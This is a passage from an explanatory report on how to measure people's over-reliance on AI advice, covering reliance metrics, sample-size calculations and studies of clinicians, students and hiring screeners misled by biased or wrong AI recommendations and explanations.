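Both ratios leave out cases in which the user's first answer matches the advice. A confident sentence could make someone surer of a wrong answer they already held, or stop them from looking it up, without changing either ratio. Schemmer and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating before and after the advice, which can capture some of this effect. With more than two options, the user and the AI can also give different wrong answers, and neither ratio counts a switch from one wrong answer to another.

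### How better accuracy can hide more over-reliance

With only two options, a disagreement between the user's first answer and the advice means that exactly one of them is right. Suppose that in such cases the company finds these results:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Users follow right advice | 60% | 70% |
| Users follow wrong advice | 30% | 45% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.70 |
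| Relative self-reliance | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The sentence reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. If the advice is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, users without the sentence make 62 right decisions, 48 by following right advice and 14 by rejecting wrong advice. Users with the sentence make 67, 56 by following right advice and 11 by rejecting wrong advice. Accuracy rises by five points, but users follow nine of the 20 wrong answers instead of six.

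If only 50 of the 100 pieces of advice are right, users make 65 right decisions without the sentence and 62.5 with it. The sentence adds 10 right decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and removes 15 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. It therefore raises accuracy when the share of right advice is above 15 / (10 + 15), or 60%, and lowers accuracy when the share is below that.

This share covers only disagreements, where the AI is right less often than it is overall. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, users answer 70% correctly on their own, and their errors are independent. The chatbot is right and the user wrong on 24% of questions, and the user is right and the chatbot wrong on 14%. The advice is then right in 63% of disagreements, so the sentence slightly improves accuracy. If users answer 75% correctly on their own, the share drops to 57%, and the same sentence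 lowers accuracy. A company that tested the sentence on novices could approve it and harm more knowledgeable users.

The used-car experiment shows a similar pattern in real data. When people saw the separate verdicts, they followed 74.7% of right advice, up from 69.8%, but rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, their accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. At these rates, it would have fallen if less than about 55% of the advice had been right. Mishra and colleagues found that the display changed behaviour only when the two verdicts agreed, so showing people a conflict did not help them catch errors.

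The change was also harder to detect by measuring accuracy. People treated both right and wrong advice differently, and each change was statistically significant. But the two changes partly cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.074).

Schoeffer and colleagues give the general reason why accuracy alone is a poor guide. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy is

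(share of advice followed × AI accuracy) + (share rejected × AI error rate)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow half of its advice at random will be right 50% of the time, and people who follow 90% will be right 66% of the time. Any feature that makes people follow the advice more often will therefore seem to improve their decisions, even if they have learned nothing about when to follow it.

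### When the answer is a number

For a question such as how many milligrams of a medicine are safe, following the advice is a matter of degree. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a user first estimates 100, the chatbot advises 140 and the user settles on 130, the weight of advice is 30 / 40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement.

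An average can hide very different behaviour. If half of the users ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had split the difference. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found three clusters in each: people who declined the advice, people who adopted it and people who compromised. The company should look at the whole distribution, because a confident sentence might turn compromisers into adopters or persuade people who would have ignored the advice, which are different problems.

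The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the user's first answer. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened. The final answer should also lie between the first answer and the advice, because a user who moves away from the advice gets a negative value, which is hard to interpret as a weight. Researchers usually exclude or cap such values, but if the feature makes users move away from the advice, doing so removes part of the feature's effect.

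*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* summarises earlier research that found people give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate. If the advice with the sentence were closer to people's first estimates than the advice without it, an effect of distance would be mistaken for an effect of the sentence.

Above all, the weight of advice does not measure whether following the advice was a good idea. In the example, a user who moves from 100 to 130 reduces their error from 20 to 10 if the true value is 120, but increases it from 10 to 20 if the true value is 110. So the company still has to vary the feature and the quality of the advice independently, and report the weight separately for advice that was closer to the truth than the user's first estimate and advice that was further away.

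### How many decisions the experiment needs

Suppose the company wants to detect the rise in over-reliance from 30% to 45%. It wants an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size (the *power*), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of decisions per condition:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

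The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much individual decisions vary, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect.

The figure of 160 decisions per condition assumes that the decisions are independent. If each person makes ten, that person's decisions will tend to be similar, because some people follow almost all the advice and others almost none. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 and each person sees only one version, the company must multiply 160 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. It then needs about 304 decisions per condition, from 31 people.

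Only cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong count towards this total. With 40 questions each and the figures from the discussion of error rates, a participant provides 14 such decisions if half of the advice is wrong and about three if a tenth is. The same calculation gives 27 people per condition at the higher error rate and 68 at the lower one. A realistic error rate is feasible here, but it requires more than twice as many people.

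Detecting the smaller change for right advice, from 60% to 70%, takes more data, about 350 independent decisions per condition. Showing that the sentence makes users worse at telling right advice from wrong takes far more. Users follow right advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice without the sentence, and 25 points more often with it. To detect that 5-point difference, the company would need about 2,850 independent decisions in each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice, with or without the sentence.

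Few experiments are that large. Mishra and colleagues recorded 3,840 decisions, 960 of them on wrong advice, and found no sign that the separate verdicts changed reliance on right and wrong advice by different amounts. With that many decisions, the smallest difference they could have reliably detected was, at best, about 10 points. Their data show that people followed more wrong advice, but don't rule out a moderate change in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

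The number of questions matters too. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied little between people but a lot between cars. On the scale of the experiment's statistical model, if people are right 65% of the time on a typical car, they are right about 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier and 42% on a car one standard deviation harder. An effect measured on ten questions may therefore not hold for others. Using many questions, and a model that allows for differences between both people and questions, as Mishra and colleagues did, guards against this.

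### Repeated exposure

Users may respond differently to the confident sentence after seeing it a hundred times. They may stop reading it, or stop checking the answers that begin with it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 dealt with such changes over time.

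They define four effects for a trial that gives some people an algorithm's help. Applied to the sentence, and measured at, say, the 50th question, these are:

- The *immediate effect* compares people who see the sentence for the first time at that question with people who have never seen it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have seen it on every question so far with people who see it for the first time.
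- The *global effect* compares people who have always seen it with people who have never seen it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who had always seen it until it disappeared at that question with people who have never seen it.

A global effect near zero can therefore hide a strong first reaction that later wears off. A sentence that does little harm in a 15-minute test could also do more harm after weeks of use.

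Showing the sentence on a random half of each person's answers requires the fewest people, but it mismeasures the effect when past exposure matters. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate this with a simple model of growing automation bias, in which people agree with an algorithm more often the more they have already used it. Suppose the sentence raises the rate at which people follow advice by 5 percentage points when they first see it, and by another 10 points if they have seen it on every earlier answer. The eventual effect on a user who always sees it is 15 points. In the random design, people have seen it on only about half of their earlier answers, so the experiment measures an effect of about 10 points.

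The simplest remedy is to show some people the sentence every time and others never. This gives the global effect but cannot separate its parts. Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design, which adds groups that start or stop seeing the feature at different points. This design gives unbiased estimates of all four effects, but they are less precise because each comparison uses fewer people. Wang and Baiocchi suggest the simpler design when there are few participants. A sensible compromise for the company is to compare "always" with "never" over several sessions and plot the difference for each session.

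### Separating how often people follow from when they follow

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance by judging each decision after the fact. A user who follows advice that had a 90% chance of being right counts as over-relying if it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition produces contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance by this definition.

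Guo and colleagues distinguish how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree from whether the person does so in the right cases. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the AI and the human are to be right in each kind of case.

Suppose the company's chatbot and its users disagree in 100 cases, and the chatbot's advice is right in 60 of them. At that rate, users make 64 right decisions with or without the sentence. Now suppose half of the questions concern common medicines, where the advice is right 90% of the time, and half concern rare ones, where it is right 30% of the time.

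A user who always followed the chatbot would make 60 right decisions, and one who always kept their first answer would make 40. The higher number, 60, is the *baseline*. An ideal user would follow the chatbot on common medicines and keep their own answer on rare ones, making 45 + 35 = 80 right decisions. This is the *benchmark*. By choosing well between the chatbot's answers and their own, a user could make up to 20 more right decisions than the baseline.

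Actual users follow the chatbot in 48 of the 100 cases without the sentence and in 60 with it. The next step is to calculate how well an ideal user would do if they had to follow the chatbot exactly that often. If they had to follow it in 48 cases, they would choose only cases about common medicines and get 78.4 right on average. If they had to follow it in 60, they would have to accept some of the poor advice on rare medicines and would get 76 right.

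| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which users follow the chatbot | 48 | 60 |
| Right decisions by users | 64 | 64 |
| Best possible result at that rate of following | 78.4 | 76 |
| Loss from following too often or too rarely | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Loss from following in the wrong cases | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Both losses are fractions of the 20 decisions that users could gain. Guo and colleagues call the first *reliance loss* and the second *discrimination loss*. Without the sentence, they are (80 − 78.4) / 20 and (78.4 − 64) / 20. Adding the sentence more than doubles the reliance loss, a harm that can't be seen from accuracy alone. But most of the loss in both conditions comes from following the chatbot in the wrong cases, so removing the sentence would help users much less than telling them that the chatbot is unreliable on rare medicines.

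With the sentence, the gap between how often users follow right and wrong advice narrowed from 30 to 25 points, so the lower discrimination loss doesn't mean that they have become better judges. When people follow advice more often, even an ideal user has to accept some bad advice, so there is less to gain from choosing cases well. The company should read the two losses together with the rates at which users follow right and wrong advice.

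Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

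In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by considering their own answers. Such a task cannot show how well people combine their own answers with the AI's advice. The company can avoid this problem by piloting its questions to find a set on which people and the chatbot are each often right where the other is wrong.

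The method's weak point is its benchmark. When every case is a different text, nobody knows exactly how likely the advice was to be right in each. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit for the benchmark by treating the experiment's own data as the true probabilities, which lets the ideal user predict outcomes unrealistically well. They calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They based their main results on the upper limit and report that they reached the same conclusions with the lower one. If the upper limit is too high, people will seem worse at choosing when to follow the advice than they are.

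### Conversations without a single right answer

The formulas assume that a user accepts or rejects one piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion. A user may also ask follow-up questions and keep only some of what they read.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. Their 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and the researchers measured how much of the planted misinformation remained in the work participants submitted. To test a feature, a researcher could plant the same errors in answers with and without it. Counting the remaining errors measures only over-reliance, because a user who discarded the chatbot's whole answer would get a perfect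 score. A full test would also count how many correct and useful statements users discarded.

Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and copying as well as final answers, because final answers don't show how a user came to accept an error. People who over-relied more tended to skip the task description at first and paste whole sections, while people who over-relied less read carefully and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, and a lack of interest in the task might explain the same habits, but recording them could help a researcher see whether a feature changes how thoroughly people check AI advice.

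### Why trust ratings are not enough

The company could use a questionnaire to ask users how much they trust answers with and without the sentence. This would be cheaper than any of these measurements, but such ratings predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's ratings of their trust and intention to rely on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the differences between people in how often they followed the advice.

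A single trust rating cannot show whether a user followed right or wrong advice, even if trust correlates perfectly with following advice. The rating would rise if a sentence made users follow both right and wrong advice more often, or right advice alone. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Ratings can also stay flat while behaviour changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, yet relative AI reliance was 9 points higher with explanations. The company could still collect ratings to help explain a change in behaviour, for example by checking whether people who followed more wrong advice also believed the chatbot had become more accurate.

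## When the advice itself follows a misleading feature

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately trained biased models to test how clinicians respond to advice based on a shortcut. They published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

### An experiment with 457 clinicians

The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. In an online survey, they diagnosed up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

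Participants diagnosed the first two patients alone and the next six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. For the last patient, they had advice from a hypothetical colleague who was always right. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Pneumonia is more common in old age, but a patient's age does not show that pneumonia is causing their breathing problem. Another biased model overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity.

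About half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray. Without AI, participants made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the standard ones raised it. At these rates, a model without heatmaps would bring no net gain in accuracy if its predictions were biased for one patient in five. The share of correct treatments also fell, from 70.3% without AI to 55.1% with the biased models, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

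Tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy with biased predictions. Participants saw the patients without AI first, and those with standard and biased predictions in the same later part of the survey, yet their accuracy rose with the standard predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the loss was in specificity, which means that participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Models built to exaggerate the likelihood of a disease would be expected to cause this error.

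### Why the heatmaps did not restore accuracy

The researchers had made the heatmaps obviously wrong. When the model relied on age, for example, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions.

To discount a misleading score, a clinician has to recognise low bone density as a sign of age, infer that the model is treating age as evidence of pneumonia, and then diagnose the patient from the remaining evidence with the score already in mind. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model can be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many had no reason to look for a bias. The sample included no radiologists, who have more practice at reading chest X-rays.

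Some wrong predictions came with no heatmap. The models scored each disease from 0 to 100, and the survey showed a heatmap only for scores of 50 or more. Participants therefore had no visual clue when a score was wrongly low.

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery, but not a recovery of more than half the lost points. Heatmaps may also add little when the advice is more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a type of heatmap.

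### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

People can also learn a biased system's errors and repeat them on their own. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed participants images of fictitious tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and asked them to decide whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half the reverse was true.

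A simulated AI system advised some participants and was right on 50 of the 60 samples. It misclassified all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it.

The second experiment added a phase in which everybody worked without AI. In the third, half of the participants had the AI first and half had it second. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, then repeated the second design with 86 medical students. These are the error rates on the 40/60 samples:

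| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third, 2023 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| Medical students, 2025 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 26% |
| | No AI in either phase | 1% | 1% |

Participants who had first practised alone still followed the AI's wrong advice, although they had just shown that they could do the task. Noticing errors was not enough to prevent this either. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

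The remaining errors do not look like a general loss of skill, because such a loss should raise errors on every kind of tissue sample, and Vicente and Matute's participants made almost no errors on the other kinds. General losses of skill may still occur. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

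Participants seem to have learned a new rule instead. For someone told that more dark cells meant disease, the AI labelled samples with 40% dark cells as diseased and samples with 30% as healthy. These labels fit a disease threshold between 30% and 40%. Anyone using that threshold would also call an evenly split sample diseased, although the instructions gave no answer for such samples. Among the medical students, those who had used the AI put 76% of the evenly split samples in the class its errors favoured, compared with 39% in the other group.

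The AI also helped the students slightly. On the other 50 samples in the first phase, their error rate was close to zero, compared with 1% without AI. This prevented about half an error per student, while the wrong advice added more than three. A similar small advantage remained after the AI was removed, which Vicente and colleagues interpret as a sign that people also learn good habits from AI. Their statistical test seems to treat each student's decisions as independent, so this small difference is less certain than it looks.

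*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments that tested whether warnings reduce the effect. Even people who were warned made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

The simulated AI in these experiments made the kind of errors a shortcut would produce, but it did so by misreading the relevant evidence, the share of dark cells, in one kind of sample rather than by relying on an irrelevant feature. The phase without AI came immediately after the first phase, and participants never learned whether their answers were right, so the experiments don't show how long the learned errors would last in ordinary practice.

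### How much of the harm comes from the feature?

Wrong advice misleads people even when no particular feature causes it. To measure what the feature adds, researchers would have to give one group errors that follow a feature and another group the same number of errors without a pattern. Neither the Michigan team nor Vicente and Matute did this. The number of extra wrong decisions is roughly

wrong pieces of advice × increase in the user's chance of error when advice is wrong

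A shortcut makes the model wrong more often. It changes the share of wrong advice that people follow only if they follow errors tied to a feature more or less readily than other errors. They might follow these errors more readily if they share the model's assumption, for instance that a breathless 85-year-old probably has pneumonia, and less readily if seeing the same error repeatedly helps them spot the pattern.

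Wrong advice can strongly influence radiologists even without a planted feature. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

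These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because the baseline is reading with correct suggestions, which may have helped, rather than unaided reading. A system that is wrong on 30% of mammograms also performs poorly. Sánchez classifies this kind of evidence as a signal that needs confirmation.

Experiments that include unaided reading also suggest that wrong AI advice can make readers less accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of aneurysm-free scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions, though each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, radiologists looked at the cancer less when the AI missed it,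 and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

The closest comparison is the Michigan team's *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). It tested 259 clinicians on patients with the same illness as in the team's 2023 study, but the wrong predictions were a model's ordinary errors. On diagnoses the team selected because the model was mostly wrong about them, the share of correct treatment decisions fell from 62% without AI to 50% with it. This 12-point drop is close to the 15-point drop the biased models caused in 2023.

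The two drops are not strictly comparable. The 2023 figure covers all three diagnoses for each patient, including any that the biased model got right, so the effect of each wrong prediction may have been larger than 15 points. Still, ordinary wrong advice did roughly as much harm as advice from a deliberately biased model. The simplest explanation is that most of the harm in 2023 came from clinicians following advice that the feature had made wrong. The feature could also have changed how much clinicians relied on the advice, but nobody measured that in these experiments.

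In 2023, participants' errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have. In 2025, unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55% of the cases where it was possible, and missed treatment also rose, from 31% to 41%.

In a second group of the 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues hid the wrong predictions and told clinicians that the model was deferring to them. Unnecessary treatment returned to 41%, but missed treatment stayed at 42%. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Another possible explanation is that clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone saw the patients without AI first and no group continued without it.

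### Why the errors fall on one group of patients

A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over is right about the patients in that age group who have it and wrong about the rest. Its errors are therefore concentrated in one group, even if its overall accuracy is high.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are aged 80 or over, and half of those 200 have pneumonia. One model predicts pneumonia for all 200 and is right about everyone else. It is 90% accurate, and its 100 errors are all false alarms in older patients. A second model is also 90% accurate, but it makes errors at the same rate in both age groups, with 20 among the older patients and 80 among the younger ones.

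If clinicians follow half of the wrong advice and make no other mistakes, either model leads to 50 wrong decisions. With the first model, these affect 25% of the older patients and none of the younger ones, while with the second they affect 5% of each age group.

The concentration of errors also affects what users can learn. A clinician who mostly treats younger patients may see a long run of correct predictions from the first model and check less carefully by the time an 85-year-old arrives. Vicente and Matute created such a run in their first experiment by placing no misleading samples among the first ten. In their second and third experiments, people who began with the AI made more errors on the later misleading samples than on the earlier ones. This is consistent with declining vigilance, though tiredness could have the same effect.

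A consistent error is also easier to learn as a rule than scattered errors are. If the ten wrong labels in the tissue task had been spread across all kinds of samples, participants would have had no shifted threshold to learn. They might have followed just as much wrong advice while they had the AI, but repeated fewer of its errors in the later phase without it. A comparison group with scattered errors would test this.

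### When the feature is a person's race or sex

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested simulated AI hiring recommendations that were biased by race, a feature that carried no information about the candidates' qualifications. They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 jobs. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI and with neutral AI. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

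The neutral AI is a control that the medical experiments lack. It shows that the biased recommendations, rather than the mere presence of an AI system, caused the unequal choices. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was wrong, and the harm appears only in the totals by race.

A trial with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had a different outcome. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

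Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The researchers found no sign that the advice affected the two groups differently (p = 0.88). They concluded that AI advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening a bias.

This result does not conflict with the hiring experiment, because the physicians had no biased advice to follow. In the trial's published version, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report that they queried GPT-4 repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and sex, and that its suggestions stayed similar. For the first two questions, every physician received the same prepared answer. The trial therefore tested whether physicians use similar advice differently depending on the patient's race and sex, and found no evidence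 that they do.

Physicians received equal advice for both patients, but their decisions remained unequal. They were 16 percentage points more accurate for the Black woman before the advice and 15 points more accurate after it. An earlier study with the same videos had found a bias in physicians' answers, and Goh and colleagues cannot explain why their result differed. With 25 physicians per patient and a single case, their study could also have missed a moderate difference in how physicians used the advice. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes gave a different answer, recommending a stress test within two to three days instead of the emergency department.

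## When an explanation shows users an irrelevant feature

In the Michigan experiment, the shortcut changed both the advice and the heatmap. To measure the effect of an explanation alone, researchers have to give every participant the same advice and change only the features shown as the reasons for it.

### Same advice, different highlighted words

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied this with 600 online participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies and judged whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. An AI model recommended an answer, and each correct decision earned a bonus of five pence. One group saw only the recommendations. Two other groups also saw feature-based explanations, shown as coloured words.

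The researchers trained two simple models on real biographies from the web. One model could use only 543 words typical of the two jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only the 214 words that best predicted a person's gender, which included pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then picked 14 biographies for which both models recommended the same answer, so the two groups received identical advice with different highlights.

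The advice mostly followed a gender stereotype. The models labelled six women as teachers and six men as professors, and were wrong about three people in each group. They were right about the remaining two people, a female professor and a male teacher. Overall, eight of the 14 recommendations were right.

Participants made the right decision 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The highlights did change how often people followed the advice. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the advice 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw task-relevant words.

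The extra overrides affected both correct and incorrect advice. People who saw gendered words rejected significantly more correct advice than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.012), which is under-reliance. People who saw task-relevant words rejected somewhat less incorrect advice than those who saw no explanation, which is over-reliance, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.097).

### Why more overriding did not bring better judgement

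Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but the highlights did not make them better at it. Those who saw explanations overrode between 31% and 52% of the advice on average, depending on how fair they thought the model was. Someone who overrode that much at random would be right only 50% to 53% of the time, less often than the participants were.

Whether a display can help with this depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong advice:

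odds that the advice is right, after seeing the display = odds before × (how often right advice comes with such a display ÷ how often wrong advice does)

In this experiment, each participant saw the same kind of highlight on all 14 biographies, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Learning that a model relies on gender is a good reason to trust the model less, but it does not help participants tell which recommendations to reject. Task-relevant words such as "kindergarten" are evidence about someone's job, but every participant could read them in the biography anyway, and the experiment excluded biographies with an obvious answer.

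Participants who saw gendered words seem to have compensated for the bias instead. They became more likely to override the model when it labelled a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. Three of the six women with that label were professors, so overriding all six would have corrected three errors and made three new ones. Compensating for the stereotype therefore could not change accuracy much in this set of biographies. It would do more damage with a more accurate model, because if advice is right nine times in ten, overriding 100 recommendations indiscriminately corrects 10 errors and creates 90.

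### The effect on errors by gender

Without an explanation, participants made these errors:

| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a teacher to be a professor | 58.9% | 39.9% |
| Judged a professor to be a teacher | 21.9% | 41.3% |

The advice itself probably caused much of the gap between men and women. It was right for every female teacher and every male professor, but wrong for three of the four male teachers and three of the four female professors.

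When gendered words were visible, the gap in the second row halved, from 19.3 to 9.7 points. Participants mistook fewer female and more male professors for teachers. When task-relevant words were visible, the gaps in both rows grew, partly because participants corrected wrong advice about men less often.

Showing the irrelevant feature improved fairness by the usual statistical measure, but Schoeffer and colleagues stress that it did so by moving errors from one group to the other. An employer who tracked only the gap between the groups would wrongly conclude that staff had learned to catch biased advice. Judging the models by their explanations would also mislead the employer, who would prefer the one with the task-relevant words even though both gave the same stereotyped recommendations for these people.

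### Gender and a stand-in for gender

In the biography experiment, many of the highlighted words had an obvious link to gender. Models often instead use a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic such as gender without naming it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women.

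The loans came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. Some participants saw the gender in the applicant's profile. Others saw a university instead, and women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender. The explanation was a bar chart showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

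Participants judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and judged ten more. The disclosure said that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that American anti-discrimination guidelines use as a warning threshold. Some participants who saw the applicants' universities also learned which colleges enrolled mostly women.

The table shows the changes in participants' own ratings and decisions. The fairness rating runs from 1 to 5, and the ratio is the acceptance rate for women divided by that for men. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

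| Change | Feature shown | Fairness rating of the model | Acceptance of women | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Gender | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Explanation added | University | (+0.11) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | Gender | (−0.01) | +8 points | (+0.09) |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | University | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
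| Bias and link to gender disclosed to people with explanations | University | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

The explanations made decisions less fair in both cases. People who saw the gender bar recognised that the model was unfair but still accepted fewer women than people who saw no bars did. People who saw the university bar did not notice the unfairness.

Disclosure reversed the damage, but people who had both the explanation and the disclosure treated women and men no more equally than people who had neither. Without explanations, disclosure had no significant effect on the ratio, although participants who learned about both the bias and the colleges did rate the model as less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants still lacked the information to decide which predictions to overturn.

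The effect of disclosure is less certain than the effect of explanations, because every participant received a disclosure between the two rounds, along with a questionnaire about fairness. No group judged a second set of applicants without either, so practice or the questionnaire could have contributed to any change between rounds.

Explanations also raised accuracy in this experiment, by about 4 points for gender and 2 for university. This does not mean that they improved people's judgement, because the researchers estimated accuracy from repayment odds that included the link they had planted between gender and repayment. A participant who marked women down therefore scored better.

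### How people read a displayed feature

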